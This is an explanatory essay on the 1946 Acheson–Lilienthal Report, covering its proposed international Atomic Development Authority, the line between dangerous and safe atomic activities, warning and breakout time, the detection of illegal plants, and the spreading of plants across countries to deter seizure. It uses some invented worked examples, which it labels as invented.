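# Clear danger signals and a year's warning in the 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority

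## What did the 1946 report propose, and what counts as warning time?

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, is a United States government plan for the international control of atomic energy. It appeared in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority (the Authority), an international body that would own and run every activity that helps solve a main problem of bomb-making. Governments and companies would keep the rest. The plan never took effect, but it addressed a problem that every arms agreement raises: if one government starts to cheat, the others have to find out early enough to do something about it.

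### Who wrote it, and for whom

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that atomic weapons were uniquely destructive, that no adequate military defence against them existed, and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. The United Nations then set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and the American delegate needed a plan to present. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, gave the task of preparing one to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee included General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme.

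Acheson's committee gave the drafting to a board of five consultants. The chairman was David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Chester Barnard ran a telephone company, Charles Thomas was a vice-president of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. The fifth member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board followed Oppenheimer's lead in putting the Authority at the centre of the plan.

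The five worked almost full time for seven weeks, toured the plants at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos, and signed their report on 16 March 1946. They had expected to list the strengths and weaknesses of some options and recommend none of them. Byrnes published the report as a basis for discussion and expressly not as policy. In June the financier Bernard Baruch took a modified version to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union proposed instead to ban the bomb first and discuss controls afterwards. According to the Department of Energy, the plan was dead by early 1947, but Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the U.S. Congress, dates the formal end of the talks to November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet test.

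### From ore to bomb

The bombs of 1945 drew their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron, an uncharged particle, hits a nucleus and splits it, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain this chain reaction. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238, which will not make a bomb.

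From refined ore, a bomb-maker can therefore take two routes:

- **Enrichment** separates the uranium-235 from the uranium-238. In a diffusion plant, for instance, pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers again and again, and each pass raises the share of uranium-235 slightly. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did this work. They were enormous and used a great deal of electricity.
- **Plutonium production** starts in a reactor, which engineers of the time called a pile. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, a different element that also splits readily. A chemical plant then extracts it. The United States did this at Hanford, Washington.

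In the 1946 debate, "fissionable materials" meant uranium-235 and plutonium. The step that remains after obtaining enough of either is building the weapon, which was Los Alamos's job.

Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, but in a reactor that also contains uranium it yields another explosive material, uranium-233. That conversion was still classified in 1946, as Wu notes, so the board could tell its readers only that thorium and uranium together make an explosive.

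All these routes begin with uranium, and rich deposits of uranium form only under special geological conditions. The board relied heavily on this. A high official had reportedly predicted that energy would soon come from common materials such as clay, and if he had been right, there would have been no specific material to control.

### Why the board rejected inspection alone

The board unanimously rejected the idea it had started with, which most people shared in 1945. That idea was to outlaw the bomb, let each country develop atomic power for itself, and send inspectors to check compliance.

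Inspection is difficult partly because peaceful and military programmes use the same ore and, for much of the process, the same plants. A power reactor that runs on natural uranium makes plutonium even if nobody wants a bomb. An inspector there sees a lawful operation and has to work out what the operators intend to do with the plutonium.

Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that inspecting a single diffusion plant under national management would take 300 inspectors. These inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They gave no calculation for the figure of 300, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

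The board also thought that good physicists and engineers would not want to spend their careers inspecting other people's plants, and that an agency without them would soon fall behind the field. Its inspectors would then be unable to look for a type of factory whose working principle they did not know.

The board gave most weight to rivalry between governments. If every government could lawfully build reactors and enrichment plants on a promise not to make bombs, each would see its neighbours acquire most of what a bomb requires. A government that suspected a neighbour would then have a motive to start a secret programme as insurance, and the neighbour could reason in the same way. The board concluded that no amount of technical skill would let inspectors cope with that pressure.

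Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Wu observes that the case against inspection began from a technical premise but rested mostly on political, social and organisational claims. Peaceful and military work with uranium do in fact overlap, but the board's claim that rivalry must wreck any inspection system was a judgement about governments, made before anyone had tried such a system on atomic plants.

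The board called inspection a vital part of any control system and tried to reduce the task to a manageable size. Under the plan, a national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so an inspector would only have to find it. The Authority's geologists would survey for ore across the world. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant in a place it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to the International Court and ask for access.

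### Dangerous and safe activities

The board classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of three problems: getting the raw materials, producing uranium-235 or plutonium in suitable quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. It also classed a plant as dangerous if minor alterations would let it solve one of these problems. A uranium mine therefore counted as dangerous, although nobody can make a bomb with a mine alone.

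| Activity | Class | Who may carry it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium (thorium to a lesser extent) | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority only |
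| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | Nations and private bodies |
| Small research reactors with "denatured" fuel | Safe | Nations, under licence |
| Large power reactors with "denatured" fuel | Safe, but marginal | Nations, under licence and some supervision |

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board argued for leaving some atomic activities to nations because a total monopoly would be hard to live under, and the irritation could make the whole plan lose support. The board also wanted scientists outside the Authority to work in the field, partly as a check on an inbred bureaucracy.

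The safe list depends on denaturing, which means mixing something into uranium-235 or plutonium so that it still works as reactor fuel but no longer as an explosive. A government could undo this, but only with a complex plant and considerable skill. The board estimated that a government that diverted the fuel of one large power reactor would need perhaps two or three years to make a small number of weapons. So "safe" meant that getting to a bomb would be slow and conspicuous.

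Denaturing is the weakest part of the scheme. Baruch himself told the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated it, and about 25 years later Wu called it a forecast that nobody had yet demonstrated. If denaturing failed, power reactors would be classed as dangerous, and the Authority would have to run them too. Even on the board's own assumptions, the Authority would have produced roughly half of all atomic power, because each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one more from the dangerous plants that made its fuel.

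The board expected the division between safe and dangerous activities to change as knowledge grew, and it made revising that division one of the Authority's permanent duties. For the same reason, it wanted the Authority to do research on explosives, since the Authority could not judge which activities were safe without knowing what could explode.

### The criteria for a workable plan

Before describing the Authority, the board set out six criteria for any plan. It has to make enforcement manageable (a), develop the useful side of atomic energy as well as police the harmful side (d), adapt to new dangers (e), and involve international action that limits rivalry (f). Criteria (b) and (c) concern what happens when somebody breaks the agreement.

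Criterion (b) requires "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" when a nation takes steps that indicate, or may indicate, the beginning of atomic warfare. The signals "must flash early enough to leave time adequate" for other nations, alone or together, to take appropriate action. A plan could meet the requirement for clarity but not the one for timing, for example if an unmistakable sign arrived a week before the first bomb was ready.

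Criterion (c) requires that if the plan fails, or the whole international situation collapses, "any nation such as the United States" must still be relatively secure compared with any other. This would have been fairly easy to satisfy during the changeover, because the United States would hand over its mines, plants and bombs in stages, and at every stage some plants would still stand on American soil. But it could not take back knowledge it had shared. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed for the negotiations alone might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. The board accepted this disadvantage because it thought the American monopoly would end anyway, with estimates ranging from five to twenty years.

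After the changeover, (c) would need a different meaning, because the United States would no longer have a lead to fall back on. The board proposed to create parity by spreading the Authority's plants and stocks across countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would gain no advantage. Until then, the arrangement favored the United States, as Soviet readers could see. Wu lists a lack of attention to Soviet requirements among the faults of the American negotiating position.

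### Warning time and the test it has to pass

How early is early enough? The board gave no general formula, but its criterion becomes testable once four lengths of time are kept apart.

**Breakout time** is the time from the start of a violation to a defined dangerous capability. Two estimates are comparable only if they use the same capability, because a government may have material for one bomb long before it has an arsenal that could change the course of a war. The best-known figure in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, "a year or more" from the seizure of a plant, is the time needed to get such an arsenal.

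**Detection delay** runs from the start of the violation until others know of it. If satellites or inspectors spot a building but governments cannot tell whether it breaks the agreement, the delay continues. Its length also depends heavily on whether the violator hides. The National Academies, the scientific advisory bodies of the United States, use "overt breakout" for the open diversion of nuclear material from declared stocks or plants. They left it out of an analysis of hidden weapons programmes because such an act gives timely warning by itself. Seizing one of the Authority's plants would be an overt breakout, with a detection delay close to zero.

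**Warning time** is what remains:

> warning time = breakout time − detection delay

It can be negative. In that case the others learn of the violation only after the violator has what it wanted.

**Response time** is how long other countries need to decide on a countermeasure and make it effective. It includes the weeks or months spent checking and arguing over the evidence, and it varies with the countermeasure. Governments can break off trade fairly quickly, but if they arm themselves from similar plants, they will need about as long as the violator did.

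The warning suffices only if warning time, which is breakout time minus the detection delay, is at least as long as response time. Since nobody knows these figures exactly in advance, a cautious planner would assume the shortest plausible breakout time and the longest plausible detection delay and response time.

Earlier detection can make up for slower agreement, as an invented example shows. A government starts a secret programme that will give it a usable arsenal in 12 months, and other governments find out after 3, which leaves them 9 months of warning. If they need 2 months to agree on a countermeasure and 4 more for it to take effect, they finish with 3 months to spare. If they need 6 months to agree, the response takes 10 months and they finish a month late. Detecting the programme after 1 month instead of 3 would give them 11 months of warning, enough for the slower response.

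## Why would running a dangerous plant nationally have been a violation in itself?

The board chose to forbid governments every activity on its dangerous list, whatever the purpose. Under this activity-based rule, governments may not mine uranium at all, so an inspector who finds a government's mine has already found a violation. A purpose-based rule would allow an activity for some purposes only, such as mining uranium for power stations but not for bombs. An inspector who found a mine would then still have to show where the ore was going, and other governments would have to infer a violation from use or intent.

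### The mine and the reactor

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board argued for this rule with two examples, a uranium mine and a reactor that makes plutonium.

If only the Authority may own and work uranium ore, a national mine is illegal from the day it opens. The board called such an opening a "red light" in itself, so nobody has to wait for evidence that the owner will misuse the ore. Inspectors would have to follow the ore through every later step if any government could mine it subject to checks on its use.

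The board also imagined an agreement that bans plutonium bombs but lets governments run reactors for heat and power. Inspectors would again have to judge intentions, and the board concluded that they could not provide reasonable security against diversion. If only the Authority may build these reactors, a national one is a violation whatever its stated purpose.

Both examples depend on the general claim in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that inspectors can spot an operation "that should not be going on at all" much more easily than they can tell whether someone is running a lawful one unlawfully.

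The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), which came out nine months after the board's plan, describes how hard that second task is. Over a year, a well-run uranium refinery could account for its material to within about one per cent of what entered it. For a refinery taking in, for example, 100 tonnes a year, that margin is a tonne, and the Commission thought a dangerous diversion at this stage would run to tons. Plants that extract plutonium were harder to check. Nobody could measure accurately how much plutonium the used fuel held, and the chemical treatment always lost some, so a thief could pass off stolen plutonium as ordinary waste. An operator could also hide extra uranium in or around a reactor, where it would absorb spare neutrons and turn into plutonium that appeared in no record.

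These findings support the board on reactors but weaken its mining example. For mines, refineries and metal works, the UN Atomic Energy Commission thought inspection modelled on ordinary commercial controls would be enough. Inspectors would need to be able to go anywhere in the plant, weigh and analyse material themselves, and order a shutdown for a full count. The Commission considered international management essential for enrichment plants, for plutonium extraction plants other than those serving small research reactors, and for preparing, storing and shipping highly enriched or pure fuel. It thought many reactors might need such management too. The Commission was not a fully independent check on the board, since it worked from limited published information and cited the board's own report. The Soviet member took no part in discussing the draft.

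Time is a better reason to forbid national mines than the difficulty of following the ore, which is a fairly weak one. Under a purpose-based rule, a government can lawfully build its mines, reactors and extraction plants, and it violates the agreement only when it diverts plutonium. By then it has done most of the work towards a bomb. Under the activity-based rule, the violation starts with the mine, so the breakout time is longer. The detection delay can also be shorter, because once somebody has found the mine, governments do not have to argue about what it is for.

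The board wrote that a national mine would be an unambiguous signal of warlike purposes, but an illegal mine by itself proves only that somebody has broken the agreement. The board wanted to ban private mining as well, and a company might dig up uranium-bearing ore for its vanadium or radium, with no intention of making bombs. The inference to war is reasonable because the Authority would sell those by-products, provide uranium and thorium for existing commercial uses, and lease fuel for licensed reactors. A government that could lawfully get everything it needed for peaceful ends would have few innocent reasons to open a mine. Those reasons would return if the Authority supplied too little or favoured some countries over others.

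### Mines, interference and seizure

An unlicensed national mine or plant was one of three danger signals in the plan, along with interference with a plant the Authority ran and the open seizure of such a plant. The three signals differed in how other governments would learn of them and how much time would be left.

An unlicensed plant serves as a warning only once someone finds it. If it is a mine, the programme is probably at an early stage, with the refinery, the reactor and the weapon still to come. If it is a plutonium extraction plant, much less time may remain, although it is just as clearly a violation.

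The Authority would not have needed to search for interference, because its own staff would have been working in the plant. The board thought that there could hardly be a clearer sign of danger, which seems too strong. Soldiers blocking the gate would be clear enough, but a customs office that holds up spare parts also interferes, and so does a local government that cuts the water supply during a drought. The plants would have delivered electricity or steam to the host country, and the board expected difficulties over the price. Some disputes would therefore have been ordinary business, and the board set no threshold at which they became a danger signal. A government could have tested the Authority by interfering in small steps, each with its own excuse.

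The seizure of a plant would have been hard to misread. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls it an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal", but does not claim that the Authority could fight off the host country's army. A United Nations guard at the plants would have been little more than a token. Unlike a government opening a secret mine, one that seized a plant would start with working equipment and possibly stocks of uranium-235 or plutonium. How much this would have helped depended on where the Authority had put its other plants.

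The board also had public opinion in mind. It wanted danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid", and most people would recognize troops at a reactor as a warning more quickly than a discrepancy in a plutonium account.

### How much a finding proves

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose that, before any inspection, other governments think there is a 5 per cent chance that a given country is violating the agreement. Under either rule, inspectors get a finding against 60 per cent of violators. The rules differ only in how often inspectors get a finding against an honest country.

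Under the purpose-based rule, a finding is an anomaly at a lawful plant, such as missing plutonium or an unexplained shutdown. Honest plants have these as well, so suppose that 10 per cent of honest countries show one. Under the activity-based rule, a finding is an illegal plant. An honest country has none, but inspectors may misread a photograph or believe a forged document, so suppose that they wrongly report one in 0.1 per cent of honest countries. If *f* stands for this rate of false findings, then:

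> chance of a violation after a finding = (0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + *f* × 0.95)

With *f* at 0.10 the result is 24 per cent, and with *f* at 0.001 it is 97 per cent. It may be easier to see with 1,000 imaginary countries, of which 50 are violators and 950 are honest:

| | Purpose-based rule | Activity-based rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What inspectors find | An anomaly at a lawful plant | An illegal plant |
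| Violators with a finding | 30 | 30 |
| Honest countries with a finding | 95 | About 1 |
| Chance that a country with a finding is a violator | 24% | 97% |
| Violators that inspectors miss | 20 | 20 |

A 24 per cent chance is nearly five times the starting figure and would justify a closer look. But a government accused on that basis could correctly point out that most countries with such an anomaly are innocent. Other governments would probably ask for more evidence, and gathering it would lengthen the detection delay.

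The last row shows a limit of the activity-based rule. The rule makes a finding far more convincing, but here it doesn't help inspectors catch more violators, and they miss 20 of the 50 under both rules. If they find nothing in a country, the chance that it is a violator falls from 5 to about 2 per cent under either rule. Suppose instead that violators hide their plants well and inspectors catch only 20 per cent of the violators. A finding under the activity-based rule would still mean a violation about 91 per cent of the time, but 40 of the 50 violators would escape.

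### Could a government have hidden a plant?

The board accepted that camouflage or a remote location could make a single illegal plant much harder to detect. But it argued that a government would need far more than one plant to arm on a scale that threatens anyone. The government would have to carry out every step from mining the ore to making the bomb, and the board thought an effort that large, with so many unusual parts, "should be impossible to hide".

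Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a secret programme needs a mine, a refinery, a reactor, an extraction plant and a weapons laboratory, and that inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding each one if it is hidden. Under an activity-based rule, all five must be hidden. If the chances are independent, the probability that inspectors find at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Under a purpose-based rule, the first four could operate openly as civilian plants and only the laboratory would have to be hidden. Inspectors would have a 20 per cent chance of finding it, though anomalies at the open plants might also expose the programme. The activity-based rule therefore makes no individual plant easier to find, but it forces a violator to hide more of them.

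The figure of 67 per cent is too high, however, because the chances of finding each plant are not independent. A government that can hide a reactor can probably hide a refinery too, perhaps on the same closed site. The warning time also depends on which plant the inspectors find, and may be very short if it is the weapons laboratory. The board was discussing a programme big enough to be a threat, so its reply does not cover a government that wants only one or two bombs.

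Barnard and colleagues were more cautious earlier in the same document, where they wrote that making bombs takes a vast scientific and industrial effort, but that this did not rule out concealment, although suitable measures could reduce the danger. The two passages are compatible if the plan itself provides those measures. In that case, the size of the programme is not enough by itself to prevent concealment, and much depends on how good the plan's surveys and access rights would have been.

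The Authority's geologists would continuously survey the world for uranium and thorium ore. The board hoped they would need less access as they ruled regions out, but they would keep the right to return to any region if new knowledge called for it. This was the only systematic, large-scale inspection the board wanted, and it was a sensible focus because nobody can make a bomb without uranium.

The board wanted control of thorium to make up for errors in the control of uranium, because a violator with enough uranium could exploit thorium as well. The UN Atomic Energy Commission found thorium harder to guard in some respects, because it often occurs in beach-type sands that can stretch for hundreds of miles, and extracting it takes fairly simple equipment. But these sands contain so little thorium that a thief would have to move a great deal of sand, and the Commission thought that frequent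 or large thefts would probably soon be discovered.

A survey of deposits would not reveal ore that a government had dug up and hidden before the Authority took over. The board did not discuss this case in detail, but it wrote that the sooner the Authority controlled raw materials, the better the chance of avoiding the more burdensome forms of inspection.

Inspectors could look for other traces further along the route to the bomb. The UN Atomic Energy Commission noted that an enrichment plant uses a lot of electricity, that some reactors need so much cooling water that they will probably stand on a river or lake, and that reactors and extraction plants leave radioactive waste. The board had also noted that the Authority would be well placed to notice large, unexplained demand for electricity, because it would itself produce power and license power plants. But these traces depend on the technology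 of the day. The board thought enrichment would quite probably always require huge plants that used a lot of power, like those at Oak Ridge, but added that this was "not a law of nature".

If the Authority suspected a plant that it had no right to enter, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested that the Authority present a prima facie case to a body such as the International Court. This meant evidence strong enough to justify an inspection unless somebody rebutted it. If the Court found the reasons adequate, it might ask the country concerned to let the Authority's people in.

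The board admitted that this idea raised many questions, and at least three of them are serious. A request is weaker than an order, and the board did not say whether a refusal would itself count as a danger signal. The Authority might also need to inspect the plant to get the evidence that would persuade the Court to allow an inspection. Finally, a three-month hearing would add three months to the detection delay, unless governments were willing to act on suspicion alone.

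The UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted the agency's inspectors to travel freely and to survey from the ground or the air, and it insisted that legal procedures must not delay legitimate access. Inspectors would generally still need demonstrable grounds for suspicion, because the Commission considered routine inspection of a country's whole industry impractical and undesirable. But some activities would be open to inspection simply because they existed, including all mining in areas likely to contain significant uranium or thorium, and any plant processing concentrates with even a small share of either. This is milder than the board's idea, since the existence of a mine would entitle inspectors to visit but would not itself prove a violation. It also eases the problem of evidence, because inspectors would not need to know what was happening inside before they asked to enter.

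### Where the signal blurs

In the example with 1,000 countries, inspectors almost never mistake a lawful plant for an illegal one. That is plausible for a uranium mine or a plant the size of Oak Ridge, but much less so for the reactors that the board wanted to leave to national governments.

A large power reactor running on denatured fuel would have been lawful under licence. The board considered it safe partly because it would contain no uranium or thorium beyond its fuel, and so would make no new bomb material. The Authority would review the design to make sure there was no place to insert either metal. Structural parts of iron or lead might be fixed so that nobody could swap them for uranium, and the Authority's engineers would visit frequently. The UN Atomic Energy Commission pointed out that a government could still redesign and rebuild such a reactor for other purposes. Inspectors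 would then have to work out whether somebody was using a lawful building unlawfully, the task the board had called so much harder. For these reactors, the plan kept a rule based on purpose, with better-informed inspectors to enforce it.

The board saw no real danger in small research reactors, even if one country had a dozen or more. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, however, warned that several small reactors together might be as dangerous as a large one. If so, inspectors could not classify a reactor without knowing how many others the country had and how much fuel they held in total.

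The Authority's own plants would also have had trouble accounting for all their material. Some would be lost in processing, and employees loyal to the host country might quietly divert some without any seizure of the plant. The board's remedy was to build control into the plants from the start. The Authority could, for instance, choose an enrichment method that was easy to audit, leave a deposit unmined if it would be hard to audit, and consider political risks when hiring. These precautions are sensible, but any theft would still have shown up first as an anomaly in the accounts, which could also have been caused by processing losses.

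Even the ban on national reactors was less clear-cut than it looks. The board wanted to treat "any move in that direction" as illegal, along with building or running a reactor. This would give the earliest possible warning, but the earlier the move, the more its illegality would depend on the builder's intent. A half-dug foundation beside a river would be a violation only if it was meant for a reactor, and someone would have to judge whether it was.

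Such cases would raise the rate of false findings. If inspectors wrongly reported 2 per cent of honest countries instead of 0.1 per cent, the chance that a finding meant a real violation would drop from 97 to about 61 per cent.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority's charter should define the clearly dangerous and the clearly safe activities, and it called the cases in between one of the most difficult problems in drafting. It also warned that the line between dangerous and safe would "not stay fixed". If someone found a way to make denatured fuel explode, for example, the reactors using it would have to move to the dangerous list. A national reactor could suddenly become illegal although its owner had done nothing new, and its existence would not be a sign of warlike intent until the owner had had a fair chance to hand it over.

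The board asked how the Authority could withdraw an activity from national hands in such a case but offered no procedure. It also left open whether the individual governments, a United Nations body such as the Security Council, or the Authority itself would decide. That choice affects the warning time, because if every government had to approve a change to the list, a newly discovered route to the bomb would stay lawful until the last of them agreed.

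## How was spreading the plants across countries meant to protect against seizure?

Since the Authority could not have fought off a host country's army, the board tried to make a seizure pointless. If several countries hosted similar plants and one government seized those on its soil, its rivals could match the gain by seizing the plants on theirs. The board called this distribution of plants and stocks a strategic balance.

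### Why a guard would not have been enough

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board expected any United Nations guard to be only a token. Defending a plant would have taken a small army, and few governments would have let one in. Even a token guard might have been useful, because the host's soldiers would have had to push it aside in public, which would have made it hard to pass off the seizure as a dispute over electricity prices.

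The board thought the "real protection" was that other countries would have plants too, so a seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage". To keep up, those countries would have had to take over the Authority's plants on their own soil and start making weapons, which could have set off an arms race. The board acknowledged this when it discussed the United States in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which promises Americans time, "if we take over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare".

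The board wanted the same arrangement to work if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed. Each host country would then be left with whatever was on its territory, without having to seize it, and the location of the plants would determine which countries had the advantage.

Balancing the plants among countries would make the hosts equally close to a bomb, but they could all be very close. The board therefore added measures to keep every host further from one. The Authority would choose the least dangerous plant designs it could, hold stocks of bomb material as low as sensible economics and engineering allowed, and keep as much of the rest as possible denatured or too dilute for weapons. Even so, a reactor needs a full load of fuel to run, so a country that hosted one would always have had a good deal of material within reach.

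### How the charter would have placed the plants

The board thought the Authority's charter would probably have to contain a systematic plan for locating its plants and stocks. Governments would then have settled the distribution before they joined, and the Authority's managers could not have changed it later to save money or under pressure from a powerful member.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the "decisive consideration" in choosing a host country for a dangerous plant is strategic rather than economic. The dangerous reactors produce heat while they make plutonium, and a power station can turn that heat into electricity, so a country short of coal might have wanted one badly. Suppose a country with neither coal nor rivers already hosts its full share of dangerous plants, while its neighbour has plenty of both. The next plant would go to the neighbour.

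Once a country was due to receive a plant, its government would have chosen a site that suited the country's economic and social needs. The country would also have received the plant's power and decided how to distribute it and who could use it.

The board had a different rule for the safe power reactors, which ran on denatured fuel. Countries might have bid for them, and those without cheap coal, oil or water power could have afforded to bid more. The board expected the dangerous plants to supply about half of all atomic power, so strategic balance would have decided where roughly half of the new electricity was generated, and bidding would have decided the rest.

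Letting governments choose the sites could have weakened the balance a little. A government considering seizure might have put its plant deep inland, next to a large garrison and far from foreign bombers. Two countries with identical plants would then have differed in how well they could hold on to them.

### Which distributions would have balanced?

As an invented example, suppose the Authority's plants have 100 units of capacity in total, where each unit can make a fixed amount of bomb material per year.

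| Distribution | Who seizes | Capacity seized | Capacity left to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One host has 70 units, three have 10 each | The large host | 70 | 30 in total, 10 per host |
| Five hosts have 20 units each | One host | 20 | 80 in total, 20 per host |
| Five hosts have 20 units each | Two hosts together | 40 | 60 in total, 20 per host |
| Five hosts have 20 units each | One host, to threaten a country without plants | 20 | None in that country, 80 in the other hosts |

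If one host has 70 units, there is no balance, because the other three could seize all the plants they host at once and still have less than half its capacity. A seizure by one of the small hosts would be much less worrying, since 90 units would remain elsewhere.

An equal split of capacity among five countries comes closest to what the board had in mind. A government that seizes its 20 units can expect the other four to have 20 each, so it gains no lead in capacity over any of them.

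Two of these hosts acting together would have twice the capacity of any other single country, and would keep that advantage unless at least two of the remaining three took over their own plants and worked together. The board wrote of seizure "by any one nation", and an equal distribution protects against that much better than against an alliance.

Adjusting the shares cannot fix this. Suppose the five hosts are the permanent members of the Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, China and the Soviet Union. With equal shares, the three Western countries have 60 units between them and the Soviet Union has 20. If the Soviet Union gets as much as those three together, it has three times as much as any one of them. As long as three of the hosts are likely to side with each other, the shares cannot be equal both between countries and between the two sides.

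If a neighbour seizes 20 units, a country with no plants has none to take over in response. It depends on other hosts to defend it, much as it would have depended on allies without the plan. The board promised that there would be no need for a sense of insecurity among "the major powers", which left out most of the world. Giving every country a plant would not have been a good answer either, because it would have meant dozens of small, expensive plants and dozens of governments able to seize one.

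A host would also gain stocks of material, which matter more than capacity in the first months. If one host's stores held enough for 12 bombs and everyone else's held enough for 2, equal plants would not soon make up the difference. The type of plant matters too. A country with a reactor but no extraction plant cannot get at its plutonium, so "similar facilities" would have had to mean a similar set of facilities in each host country.

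Even with identical plants and stocks, the government that moves first has a head start. If each host country's plants can make material for one bomb a month, and the other hosts wait three months before taking over theirs, the seizing country will stay three bombs ahead for as long as output is equal. That lead matters a great deal at three bombs to none, but much less at thirty to twenty-seven. A government planning a seizure could also have lengthened its lead by secretly preparing weapon designs in advance.

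### The American plants during the changeover

The balance would have existed only after the Authority had built plants in other countries. Until then, the distribution would have looked like the first row of the table, or worse, because Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos were all in the United States, as were the finished bombs and the stocks of undenatured material.

The board acknowledged in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that other governments had no security against atomic attack except American goodwill or secret atomic programmes of their own. It said they could feel safer only as the Authority placed similar plants within their borders.

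The plants' locations were a selling point in Washington. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down, because some plants would be on American soil at every stage.

This passage owed much to pressure from Acheson's committee. Wu relates that in their first version the consultants wrote almost nothing about stages except that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Three committee members argued for more: General Groves, Harvard president James Conant, and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research. Groves wanted stages explicit enough to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

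Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. He argued that ending the American monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily stronger. His argument also points to a limit of strategic balance in general, since equal atomic plants do not make countries equally strong. The more evenly the Authority spread the plants, the more the size of ordinary armies would have mattered.

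The consultants thought it was bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan. They added the section anyway, partly because somebody else would have written it if they had refused. But they left the timetable to negotiation because they thought it would affect whether governments accepted the plan, not whether the plan could work.

An example with invented numbers suggests how much depended on that timetable. Suppose the American plants have 100 units of capacity and keep running, and the Authority adds 10 units a year in each of four other countries. After two and a half years, those four together match the United States, but each has only 25 units and does not match it alone until the tenth year. If the Authority closes half of the American capacity at the start, each of the four matches what remains after five years.

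Other governments would have had to make their concessions much earlier. The board wanted the Authority to get control of raw materials first, so foreign geologists might have been surveying Soviet ore while Oak Ridge and Hanford were still operating. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the early talks and planning "need not alter the operation of these plants", though the Authority might set up interim accounting there. The charter could also have delayed the Authority's research on explosives until a late stage, and the United States would then have kept its knowledge of bomb design to itself until that stage.

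The plan therefore promised other countries a balance of plants only after a period of unknown length, during which the United States could have backed out without losing much. In return, they would have given up the right to start their own programmes, which the board thought was their only other protection. A Soviet government that distrusted Washington had good reason to find this unattractive, even if it believed the final distribution would be fair.

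### Quotas in the United Nations plans

The UN Atomic Energy Commission did little with the idea in its first year. By its report of December 1946, it had considered seizure "only in preliminary terms" and thought the main questions were political. But it did conclude that technical measures could make a seizure less profitable. It considered concentrated or pure nuclear fuel so dangerous that the agency should time each stage of production to keep as little as possible in storage or transit, without unduly hampering peaceful work.

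The second report, of September 1947, went further. According to Wu, it required the treaty to set the principles for distributing production plants and weapons-grade stocks, so that no location would gain a military advantage from having a larger share than the others. The international agency would not set this policy itself, because such decisions affected the security of the whole world. As in the board's plan, the agency would need a country's agreement on where to put a plant within its borders.

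The aim was to "minimize the possibility" that an aggressor could gain a military advantage from a seizure. This wording was more cautious than the board's claim that seizures would bring no immediate tactical advantage. The rule was also broader in one respect, because it covered plants that use nuclear fuel as well as those that make it. If it applied to the safe power reactors, countries could not simply have bid for them.

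To turn such principles into a treaty, governments would have had to agree on quotas, meaning fixed shares for each country. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists quotas under the mining of ore and under the production and storage of nuclear fuel. Ore needs quotas because nobody can move a deposit. The board had already asked in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* which mines the Authority should work when it did not need them all. If the Authority used up one country's ore and left another's in the ground, the second country would be better placed to arm if the agreement collapsed.

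Governments would have found it hard to agree on each country's share. Equal shares would have suited a small host. A large country could have asked for shares in proportion to its population or its need for power, and a country rich in uranium for shares in proportion to its ore. Each division could be defended as fair, but only equal shares give the balance in the second row of the table. Governments never settled the matter. A speaker in a United Nations committee still listed the location of plants, the distribution of quotas and the stages of the transition among the important unsolved questions.

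### What the Soviet delegates objected to

The Soviet Union rejected international ownership itself, so the debate seldom reached the size of each country's share. Wu reports that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called the whole concept "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He said that an agency that owned and managed the plants would interfere in the internal life of states and eventually make arbitrary decisions about matters that were theirs alone.

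In March 1947 he took the argument to the Security Council. According to a press report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he warned that unlimited control would bring unlimited interference, and that under international management countries would split the profits according to their shares. He also repeated the Soviet demand to destroy the bombs before any treaty. That would have removed part of the American advantage at the start, but Oak Ridge and Hanford would still have been in the United States.

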